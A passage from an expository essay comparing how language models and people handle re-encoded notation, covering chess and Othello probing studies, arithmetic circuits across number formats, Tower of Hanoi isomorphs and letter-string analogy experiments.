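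Legal destinations were harder to predict. The model without piece letters gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games and 74.0% after training on 15,000. These scores suggest that the larger training set taught the model to track the board, but they don't show how the model represents the board internally.

### How a probe is trained

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal activity. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games in PGN, one character at a time, and then built probes for the position on the board. The procedure has four steps:

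1. Run the model on 10,000 games that it didn't see in training. At each move, save the 512 numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. Label each set of numbers with the true position.
3. For each of the 64 squares, find the weights that best turn the 512 numbers into 13 scores, one for each kind of white or black piece and one for an empty square. The highest score is the probe's answer.
4. Test the probe on another 10,000 games.

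A linear probe only multiplies the model's internal numbers by weights and adds up the results. It is too simple to work out the board position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the model must already have done most of that computation.

Karvonen's best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The same kind of probe scored 74.7% on an untrained model with random weights, probably because many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on an untrained one.

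Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves because earlier work on the board game Othello had found that a model represents squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than as white or black. Descriptive notation is also written from the point of view of the player who is moving, but that doesn't mean a model with this kind of representation could interpret the notation.

### Editing the internal board

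A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, a researcher can change that information inside the model and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Suppose the model is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. The probe's 512 weights for a pawn on c2 define a direction in the model's internal activity. Karvonen subtracted a multiple of these weights from the activity, which should remove the pawn from the internal board, and left the game record in the prompt unchanged. If the model uses that board, its next moves should be legal in the position without the pawn.

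The table shows the percentage of legal moves for the larger model, from 5,000 positions with five moves each.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0% could come from the edit just making the model less likely to move the deleted piece. The fall on the real board is stronger evidence, because some of the newly illegal moves, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2, put a piece on the square the edit had emptied, as if the pawn had gone. However, the edit also blurred the positions of other pawns, which may have caused some of the illegal moves.

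Karvonen also found that internal activity reflects the players' skill, and that adding a "high skill" direction to it could improve play. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model won 16.7% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, but 43.2% with the direction added. The model may have predicted weak moves because the random opening resembled the play of weak players. Nobody seems to have tested whether an unfamiliar notation has a similar effect, but if a model associates the notation with beginners, it might score lower even if it could read every move.

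### Illegal moves from an accurate board

Karvonen's method came from research on OthelloGPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on Othello games. By Karvonen's account, they used probes to recover the model's internal representation of the board, edited that representation, and found that the model then made moves that were legal in the edited position. This worked for a model trained on random games but worked poorly for one trained on about 133,000 human games.

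An editable board doesn't rule out the heuristics hypothesis. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) says later work found that OthelloGPT's world model is fragmented, citing the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. If many narrow rules each update part of the board, a probe may find an accurate board in ordinary games, and the gaps between the rules will matter only in unusual games.

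Balogh and Jelasity searched for such gaps in chess. They call a model sound if it never continues a legal game with an illegal move. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, on games in coordinate notation, then had a program play White against each one. On every turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the 24 models was sound. Those trained on at least 8 million games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the opponent forced the models trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move in over 97% of games.

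A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, failing in just under 40% of games against this opponent and 11% against one that moved at random. When each game began with 30 random moves by each player, those figures rose to 86% and about 50%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had seemed sound because it tended to keep games similar to those in its training data. General-purpose models also made far more illegal moves in unusual positions.

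Many of the models also failed abruptly when a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract board, which wouldn't depend on a game's length. But the cause may be more ordinary, because models of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the text, and training never adjusted the numbers for places beyond the end of the longest game.

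When an opponent tried to confuse the internal board, the models trained on the largest datasets did make illegal moves, but only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe found. (The paper's text describes this share the other way round, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) So the models usually played these moves even though they were also illegal on the board that the probe found. Training a model to predict the board as well as the next move barely changed its soundness.

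Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by a probe mostly plays no causal role, which seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. But their probes read only the last layer, while Karvonen's 16-layer model represented the board most accurately around layer 12. By the last layer, a model may have finished using the board and keep only a copy that no longer affects the move. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't edit the board, which would have been a more direct test.

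The missing-check-sign experiment suggests that a model can represent the board accurately and still not rely fully on that representation. The experiment also used a model that Karvonen had trained on 16 million PGN games. When the plus sign was missing, the share of its replies to check that were legal fell from 99.3% to 57.6%. A model that always worked from a complete board would have detected the check without the sign. The local-heuristics hypothesis predicts this kind of failure, in which a small change to the text removes a cue that one rule depends on.

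Two other projects test whether a model tracks the board without looking inside the model. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the legal moves in a model's predicted position with those in the true one, so an error counts for more if it affects what the players can do. The paper reports that language models have trouble keeping a coherent position over long games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) covers castling rights, en passant captures and the move counters in a FEN string, as well as the location of the pieces.

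All the board representations described so far come from small models trained on a single notation. Karvonen's models accept only the 32 characters that PGN moves require, which wouldn't include P for pawn, so they couldn't take P-K4 as input. The models of Toshniwal and colleagues and of Balogh and Jelasity had a token for each square and couldn't take a move such as N-KB3. These results show that a model can learn to follow a game from its notation, but not that a second notation would lead to the same internal board.

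### One game in several notations

The closest experiment to the missing one is *mOthello*, in which Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained small models on the same Othello games written in two or more artificial notations. The simplest kind of notation gives every move its own token. Another kind splits each move into one to three tokens, and a third writes the column and row separately, so that a1 becomes a followed by 1.

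Hua and colleagues trained a probe on one notation and tested it on another. If the model uses the same internal board for both, the probe should work equally well in either. They also varied how many moves had the same token in both notations. The table shows the percentage of squares the probe got right in the notation it wasn't trained on.

| Moves with a shared token | Both notations use one token per move | One token per move and split tokens | One token per move and column plus row |
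|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| 1 | 82% | 47% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

When the notations shared no tokens, the model learned a separate representation of the board for each, even though the notations were exact translations of each other. Each representation was accurate, since a probe trained and tested in the same notation classified 96.5% of squares correctly. Sharing the tokens for four moves was enough for the model to use one representation for both notations.

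Editing led to the same conclusion. An edit based on the other notation's probe worked almost as well as one based on the probe for the notation in use if the model had a shared board, but no better than making no edit if it didn't.

A model can represent the board the same way in two notations and still have a separate skill for turning that representation into a move in each. Hua and colleagues first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement, and then fine-tuned them on more varied games in one notation. The models improved in that notation but got worse in the other, even when the probe showed that the two notations shared a board representation.

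Using a common notation for the answers did help. When models read games in either of two notations but always wrote their moves in a third, fine-tuning on games in one of the two also improved play on games in the other. Play improved as much in the other notation as in the one used for fine-tuning when both used a single token per move, and somewhat less otherwise.

A model might easily connect algebraic and coordinate notation, because both use the same names for squares. Descriptive notation shares piece letters and O-O for castling with algebraic notation, but otherwise has much less in common with either. However, Hua and colleagues found that two notations with no tokens in common can become aligned if each shares some with a third. English commentary on chess games might provide such a link for a general-purpose model.

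The comparison is limited because the Othello models saw each notation equally often, whereas chess text contains far more algebraic than descriptive notation. A general-purpose model also learns many other things that could help it translate between the two. But the experiment shows that a model doesn't automatically merge two notations just because they describe the same game.

### Numbers in digits, words and code

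Researchers can use numbers to study general-purpose models, which have seen the same quantities written as digits, as words and in programs. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from Llama 3 8B's mistakes in addition. When the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one incorrect digit.

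This suggested that the model stores a number digit by digit instead of as a single quantity. To test the idea, Levy and Geva trained probes that place each digit on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. In base *b*, the digit *t* goes to the point

(cos(2π*t*/*b*), sin(2π*t*/*b*)).

When the base-10 digits are arranged in a circle, 0 is next to 9 and opposite 5. The probes recovered every base-10 digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%. A probe that tried to recover the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

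Levy and Geva then edited the model's activity to move a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit without carrying. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced the exact intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, though about half of its answers were close. So the model uses these digits, but probably alongside other information about the number.

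The probes, trained only on digits, also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. This is evidence for a shared core, but that core suits some notations better than others. If a model represents quantities in base-10 digits, "fifty-seven" and 57 can lead to the same pair of digits, but a sum in base 9 has no equally convenient internal form.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) compares ordinary decimals with scientific notation, in which 5,700 becomes 5.7 × 10³. It reports that a single linear probe on Mistral 7B could estimate a number's size from either notation with a typical error of 2.3%, which rose to about 19% on numbers from real scientific papers. The probe was trained on both notations together, so it may have combined two separate signals. Success on one notation after training only on the other would be stronger evidence that the two share a representation.

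Circuits shared between formats would matter more if they predicted which problems a model gets right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on the same 2,000 sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had one example to follow and had to answer without reasoning first. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

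For each notation, de Varda and colleagues estimated which units in the model contributed most to its answers. They compared the model's activity on a sum such as 44 + 22 with its activity on 44 − 22, and kept the top 1% of units. About a quarter of the units important for English sums were also important for digits, compared with roughly one in seven for Spanish, one in eight for Italian, and about one in a hundred expected by chance.

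Models with more overlap between digits and English words also did better in English. When a model hardly used its digit units on an individual sum in words, it almost always got the answer wrong, and when it did use them, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

These results fit a shared core that the model reaches easily from digits, less easily from English and only occasionally from Italian, but the training-frequency account would predict much the same order. De Varda and colleagues also measured which units were active, not what those units computed, and they acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap predicts success.

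Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also found similar circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) for arithmetic written in numerals and in words. But the models used different circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 and to spell out that expression in words. So in the five models they studied, the task affected the circuit more than the notation did. This is consistent with the modest overlap that de Varda and colleagues found, because two circuits can be much more alike than those for unrelated tasks and still differ in most of their parts.

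Format can have a large effect on accuracy even when every version uses digits. In Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, the smallest of three Llama models solved 73.3% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as Python code, 48.2% as word problems and 21.0% in plain arithmetic symbols.

Naganna and colleagues looked for the individual neurons behind such answers. They cite earlier research that described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range and others when the result has a certain remainder. They also cite Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which instead describes separate paths for rough and precise calculation. Naganna and colleagues found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Disabling these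 neurons badly damaged the models' arithmetic, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the failures come from the circuit's state.

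However, the copied activity may have contained the answer itself. It came from the later layers when the model was about to write the result, and the result could already be decoded with probes from many of those layers. The experiment therefore shows that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but gives less information about where the failed attempt went wrong.

It also shows that the heuristics hypothesis and the shared-core hypothesis can both be right. The shared part of a model's arithmetic may be a collection of narrow rules. In that case, a perfect translation into the familiar notation would remove the notation gap but leave the errors the model makes regardless of notation.

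Experiments with unfamiliar numerals give more direct evidence that models have trouble translating the notation. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that models' accuracy dropped substantially when arithmetic problems used digits from less common scripts. The title shows the same number in ordinary digits and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Worked examples and an explicit list matching each numeral to its ordinary equivalent greatly narrowed the gap. A list of ten symbols can't teach arithmetic, so the models must already have had the skill but been unable to apply it reliably to the unfamiliar digits.

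### A test with two chess notations

No published study appears to have probed the same language model in two chess notations. A researcher could give an open model the same games in algebraic and descriptive notation, train a probe to read the board position from the model's activations on the algebraic version, and test that probe on the descriptive version. A second probe, trained only on the descriptive version, would show whether the model represents the board in a different form when it reads that notation.

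| Probe trained on algebraic games | Probe trained on descriptive games | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the correct board | Finds the correct board | The model reads both notations into one board, so any remaining failure lies in choosing or writing the move |
| Finds a board with systematic errors | Finds the same errors | A shared core with a weak translator |
| Fails | Finds the correct board | Separate representations, as in the Othello models without shared tokens |
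| Fails | Fails | No usable board in descriptive notation |

The kind of error would also help explain the failure. If Black's P-K4 puts a pawn on e4 on the internal board instead of e5, the model is reading the move from White's side. If the pieces become less distinct as the game goes on, the model is more likely to be losing track of the position.

The researcher should then use the probe trained on the algebraic games to edit the model's internal board while it reads descriptive notation. If removing a pawn from that board changes which moves the model plays, the two notations share a board that the model uses to choose moves.

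Reasoning models complicate the test because they can translate a game in writing before they choose a move. Such a model might not represent the board at all after reading the game in descriptive notation, but represent it accurately a few hundred tokens later, once it has rewritten the moves in algebraic notation. The researcher would therefore have to run the probe throughout the model's reasoning.

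## How people cope with changed notation

People, too, often translate unfamiliar notation before they answer. A chess player who knows only algebraic notation can work out that White's N-KB3 means Nf3, but this takes some time and the player may make a mistake. Those who treat a notation gap as a special weakness of language models usually assume that people have little or no such gap. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1970s, mostly with puzzles, and the assumption holds for some tasks but is badly wrong for others.

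### A number game in disguise

Two players take turns picking a digit from 1 to 9 that neither has picked before. The first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Suppose the first player picks 5, the second picks 9, and the first picks 2. The second player then picks 8 to block 2 + 5 + 8. The first player picks 6 and can't be stopped, because 2 + 6 + 7 and 4 + 5 + 6 both make 15 and the opponent can take only one of 7 and 4.

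Most people need to do some arithmetic to see this. It is much easier to see when the digits are arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The square has eight such lines, and each sums to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different digits sum to 15 (9+5+1, 9+4+2, 8+6+1, 8+5+2, 8+4+3, 7+6+2, 7+5+3 and 6+5+4), and each set is one of the lines. Picking a digit is therefore the same as marking a cell, and the number game is tic-tac-toe. In the game above, the first player took the center and two corners, which left both the top row and a diagonal open.

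Psychologists call such pairs problem isomorphs, meaning puzzles with the same structure but different descriptions. Here, a list of nine entries is enough to re-encode one puzzle as the other, much as a list of ten words disguises Blocksworld.

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, use the term "representational effect" for the large differences in behavior that can result from representing the same problem in different ways. Their simplest example is multiplication, since 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. Familiarity can't be the whole reason, because Arabic numerals also line up in columns that suit the usual method. Similarly, tic-tac-toe is equivalent to a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and try to get three that add up to 15. The grid lets a person look for three in a row instead of adding. A language model that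 receives the grid as a string of tokens may get less help from its shape, but its training data probably includes a great deal about tic-tac-toe.

### Monsters and globes

The best-known isomorphs are versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. In two of them, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes. The monsters pass globes to one another in the Move version, while in the Change version each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

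| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of the globe a monster holds |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disk can't go on a smaller one | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger one | A globe can't change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

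Large and small also trade places, so the largest globe behaves like the smallest disk. Otherwise, the puzzles match move for move.

People nevertheless took about twice as long to solve the Change version as the Move version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) then tested a wider range of disguises and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the original puzzle with disks and pegs, which was the easiest version. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reviews these results and attributes the differences mainly to the limits of working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once.

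Suppose the medium monster in the Move version is holding the large globe and should end up with the medium one. The solver has to compare two globes in different places, notice that the large one is in the way, and move it first. In the Change version, the solver also has to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it. People took longer to judge whether a single move was legal when they had to picture more objects and places.

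These differences in judging single moves were too small to explain a ratio of 16 to 1 directly. According to Kotovsky and Kushmerick, the harder rules left people with too little memory to plan even two moves ahead. People therefore moved without a plan, and after most of their solving time they were no closer to the goal than at the start. Once they could apply the rules easily, they usually finished within about a minute, and this last stretch was equally fast in every version.

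Comparisons between people and models have to distinguish time from accuracy. If a hypothetical puzzle took people 2 minutes in one version and 32 in another, they would fail the second version under a 10-minute limit but might be equally accurate on both with an hour for each. The closest equivalent of time for a model is the number of reasoning tokens it uses. o1-preview used many more of them to decode rare ciphers, even where its accuracy didn't fall.

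### Oranges, donuts and coffee

Zhang and Norman tested whether a puzzle gets easier when its objects enforce the rules. In one experiment, 18 students each solved three versions of the Tower of Hanoi that had the same three rules. In each version, a waitress had to rearrange a customer order.

- With oranges on plates, students had to remember every rule.
- With donuts on poles, they could reach only the top donut, so the poles enforced one rule.
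- With full cups of coffee, stacking also enforced a second rule, because a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee.

The oranges version took the most time and moves and led to the most errors. The coffee version was significantly easier on all three measures, while the donuts version fell in between and didn't differ significantly from the coffee version. Every error broke a rule that the students had to remember. They had recited those rules twice without a mistake before starting, so people can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it, as GPT-4o did with cipher substitutions.

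The objects also affected how students solved the puzzle. They moved the smallest object to its final place first in 16 of the 18 coffee games but in only 11 of the 18 orange games. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups made this strategy easier to discover.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a pure change of notation. Its nine versions had the same three rules, which the 36 students had to memorize, and differed only in whether size, color or location carried the information. Students were faster and made fewer errors when location carried it. The paper also reports a tenfold difference in solution time, but that was between puzzles with different rules, so it isn't evidence about the effect of notation.

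Working on paper can also slow people down. *Thinking With a Mouse* found that people who could move the globes directly on a screen solved the Change version in half the time it took people using pencil and paper.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

People and models have also taken the same test of letter-string analogies, a kind of puzzle introduced by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The solver sees how one string changes and makes the equivalent change to another. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m.

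Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data, and they tested it with a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w and, a few letters later, continues t n j r q a h.

In this alphabet, the example above becomes x y l k → x y l w, and the task is to change t n j r in the same way. The answer is t n j q, because q follows r. This is a re-encoding because each letter is replaced by the letter at the same position in the new alphabet. Keeping the string a b c d and changing only the order of the alphabet would be a rule change, since e would no longer follow d.

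GPT-3 did poorly in the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then compared people and models more systematically. They gave 14 problems to each of 263 people recruited online. Some problems used the ordinary alphabet, some an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and some a row of symbols that weren't letters. The alphabet was always printed with the problem. They gave the same problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

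On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across all the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. Other problems added complications, such as a longer or reversed string.

| Added complications | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

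A single complication lowered people's accuracy far more than an unfamiliar alphabet did. People coped well with the new notation when the problem was easy, but their accuracy dropped substantially on symbols when the problem also had a complication. Stevenson and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested children as well as adults. According to Lewis and Mitchell, it also found that models did poorly on unfamiliar versions compared with people.

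The conditions favored people in one respect, because the models had to answer immediately, without any written reasoning, while people were expected to take 20 to 30 minutes over the whole session. Lewis and Mitchell chose simple prompts because the original claim about GPT-3 was about prompts of that kind.

In the same study, another 301 people solved grids of digits with one empty cell. For example, if the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, the missing digit is 5. One variant replaced the digits with symbols, and another moved the empty cell from the last position to a random one.

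| | Original | Symbols for digits | Gap in a random cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Here the change of notation made almost no difference to people or GPT-4, and GPT-4 outscored people in both notations. Moving the gap without changing the symbols lowered GPT-4's score by 33 percentage points. The symbol version left out problems that depend on numerical order, so solvers only had to tell the symbols apart. In the letter-string problems, they also had to use an order they had just been given, which may be why unfamiliar symbols lowered the models' scores there.

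### Was the trouble only counting?

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. It argued that a solver must find two letters' positions in the list to see how they are related, and that models were known to count badly. When asked how far apart two nearby letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

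Researchers gave people and GPT-4 problems in Hodel and West's alphabet. The relevant letters were next to each other in half the problems and two places apart in the other half. Separate groups of 99 and 97 people took the two halves. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems. It did somewhat better when allowed to reason in writing, but still much worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, but solved 22.5% when told not to use code.

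Without being told to, GPT-4 used the code to replace each letter with its position, so x y l k became a run of consecutive numbers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this translated the problem into a familiar format, but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them.

Lewis and Mitchell argue that the problems don't require counting. To continue t n j r, a solver only needs to find the letter after r in the alphabet given in the prompt, which is q. When they asked GPT-4 which letter followed another in their own alphabets, it was almost always right, even for letters moved from their usual position. Difficulty with counting is therefore a weak explanation for failures on adjacent letters, though a better one for failures on letters two places apart.

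Code also didn't help with everything. The error counts in the 2024 preprint of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's reply imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 problems with adjacent letters and 30 of the 60 with letters two apart. It failed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. It also failed nine of ten problems about extending a sequence by two places, but it failed those because it hadn't used code to measure the interval, which fits the counting explanation well.

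Some of these answers were marked wrong only because they followed a different rule from the one the examiners chose. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The expected answer is j r q a h, which sorts the letters by the problem's alphabet. But the example also fits a rule that swaps the second and fourth letters, which would give h a q r j. In the first version of their study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found that about 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. In the published reply to the study, the share for GPT-4 was 38% when it could use code, close to the share for people.

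Newer models have made this dispute largely outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' test.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
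| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study scored 51.5% on problems with letters two apart. Four of the five models did better, and GLM-5.3 did much worse. Long and colleagues do not mention any code tools. Even with low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with adjacent letters.

We can't calculate a notation gap from these scores, because the models weren't tested on the ordinary alphabet. All the problems also use a single shuffled alphabet, and Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet has been public since 2023. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 with code on a new alphabet and found almost the same accuracy, but the 2026 models would need their own test.

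### First attempts, recovery and awareness

A single score combines several kinds of trouble that a solver can have with a new notation. The first-attempt drop is the notation gap before any practice. Recovery is how quickly the gap closes as the solver works through more problems. Awareness is how well the solver can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

The letter-string studies mainly measure how accurately people solve problems with little practice. Each person in Webb and colleagues' study solved only six problems, one of each type, so they had little chance to improve. The monster puzzles provide better evidence about recovery, because people began by making illegal moves and gradually learned to apply the rules.

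Learning one version of a problem doesn't immediately help people with another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practiced on a Move problem and then tried Change problems. The practice didn't help on the first trial, but it did by the third. A tester who stopped after one trial would have concluded that people's skill was tied to the first description. Under the separate-routines hypothesis, models' skill is tied to descriptions in the same way.

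Models vary widely in how much they gain from examples. Examples greatly improved GPT-4's arithmetic in base 9 but barely helped models write programs in esoteric languages. A model also normally loses what it picked up from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. Repeating a question in fresh conversations therefore measures random variation in the model's answers rather than the effect of practice. To compare recovery fairly, a tester would give people and models the same sequence of problems with the same feedback, keep the model's earlier attempts in its prompt, and plot accuracy against the number of problems seen.

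Solvers benefit from noticing their own confusion because they can then slow down, check or ask for help. Suppose two solvers each get 60 of 100 re-encoded problems right. The first marks 35 of their 40 wrong answers as doubtful, along with 5 right ones, and the second marks none. Their notation gaps may be identical, but the first solver is much safer to rely on.

Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people did better because they can reflect on their own thinking, but they didn't test this. People's accounts of their thinking don't always match their performance. In the transfer study, what people could explain after solving a puzzle had no simple relation to how well they had done or how well they did next.

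Evidence is mixed on whether models can detect when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4 with code sometimes refused to solve a letter-string problem on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain. Webb and colleagues repeated the request until it answered, so their accuracy figures don't show whether it had refused the problems it was most likely to get wrong. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models tend to be more confident when they are right, and that both models and people reason less well about material that is abstract or conflicts with prior beliefs. But that study used logic problems in ordinary language. Other evidence suggests that models detect their errors less well in unfamiliar notations. GPT-4 gave fluent but wrong cipher solutions, and some models called rotated chess positions illegal instead of indicating that they might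 have misread them.

### Chess players with an old book

The history of chess notation is only weak evidence of how players cope with a change in notation. *Chess Life*'s readers resisted algebraic notation, which shows what they preferred but not how many moves they misread. The ambiguous entries that Winter found came from experts who had used descriptive notation for years, so they don't show how players handle an unfamiliar notation.

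A player working through an old book also usually has a board. The board shows the position after each move, so a player who reads PxP can look for a pawn that can capture another. Like the coffee cups, the board means the player has less to keep in memory. A model that gets only the list of moves is more like someone reading the book without a board.

A tester could recruit chess players who know only algebraic notation, give them a one-page key to descriptive notation, and ask for the position after ten moves of an unfamiliar game. Half the games would be in each notation, and players would follow some games in each notation with a board and some without. The tester could measure all three kinds of trouble by timing every answer, repeating the test over several sessions and asking players to mark answers they doubt. Models could take the same test with the same key. Where players would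 have a board, models would get the updated position after each move.

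## Whether the failures show a lack of understanding

The students who broke the rules of the waitress puzzles had just recited them perfectly, and few people would say that they hadn't understood them. Critics often draw that conclusion when a language model does something similar in an unfamiliar notation. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Anyone who understands a task can do it in any notation they can read.
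2. The model can read the new notation.
3. The model fails at the task in the new notation.
4. Therefore, the model doesn't understand the task.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion about a model and a task has to say which of the three premises is false in that case.

*PlanBench* nearly states premise 1 when it says that the new names in Blocksworld should not have affected reasoning. Kambhampati (2024) gives the reasoning behind this in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, which argues that language models do "approximate retrieval", piecing together a likely continuation from text they have seen. On this view, disguising the names in a planning problem makes retrieval harder but leaves the planning unchanged, so a model that really plans should do as well as before.

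The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on different chess layouts similarly argued that people build an internal model of the game and search it for a good move, so the format hardly matters after a little practice. Premise 1 doesn't allow for this practice.

### Marcus's and Kreinin's examples

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay from June 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack world models, meaning stable internal representations that they keep up to date. In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made such a move in a game. In another, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves after four and six moves.

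Marcus also played tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3, using y and z instead of X and O. Marcus won the first game in four moves, but Grok 3 missed the three in a row and kept playing. Marcus then won two more games, one of them in three moves, which is possible only if the opponent fails to block.

This is a real re-encoding, since two substitutions translate every board. But Marcus reports no games with X and O, so we can't tell whether the notation affected performance. Models also misjudged ordinary boards. Somani (2024) gave two models 100 random boards with X and O and asked whether each had a winner, was a draw or was unfinished. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 53%. Marcus concedes that o3 might have done better than Grok 3.

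In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer Yosef Kreinin, writing as yosefk (2025), describes playing chess against unnamed models. He deliberately played weak moves that they would rarely have seen. One model replied sensibly until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When Kreinin tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. The position was unfamiliar, but Kreinin doesn't mention any change of notation.

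Kreinin also cites a write-up about language models not knowing that rotating a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the game. The equivalence is exact, because a rotation turns every winning line into another winning line. But a blog discussion, *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025), includes a chatbot's short proof of this. One reader presented the rotated game to Claude Opus 4.1 as a new invention, and it replied that the game was not new.

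| Example | What changed | Comparison with the familiar version |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's tic-tac-toe with y and z | Notation | None |
| Illegal chess moves by ChatGPT and o3 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Kreinin's chess games | Familiarity of the position | None |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, chess move by move | Mainly layout | More illegal moves than with the game in one block |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | Notation | 1 problem solved out of 600, instead of 210 |

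Only the Blocksworld example changes the notation alone and includes a score for comparison. The chess examples may be stronger evidence that a model understands the game poorly, because difficulty with translation can't explain an illegal move in ordinary notation. But they support a different argument, which doesn't rely on premises 1 and 2.

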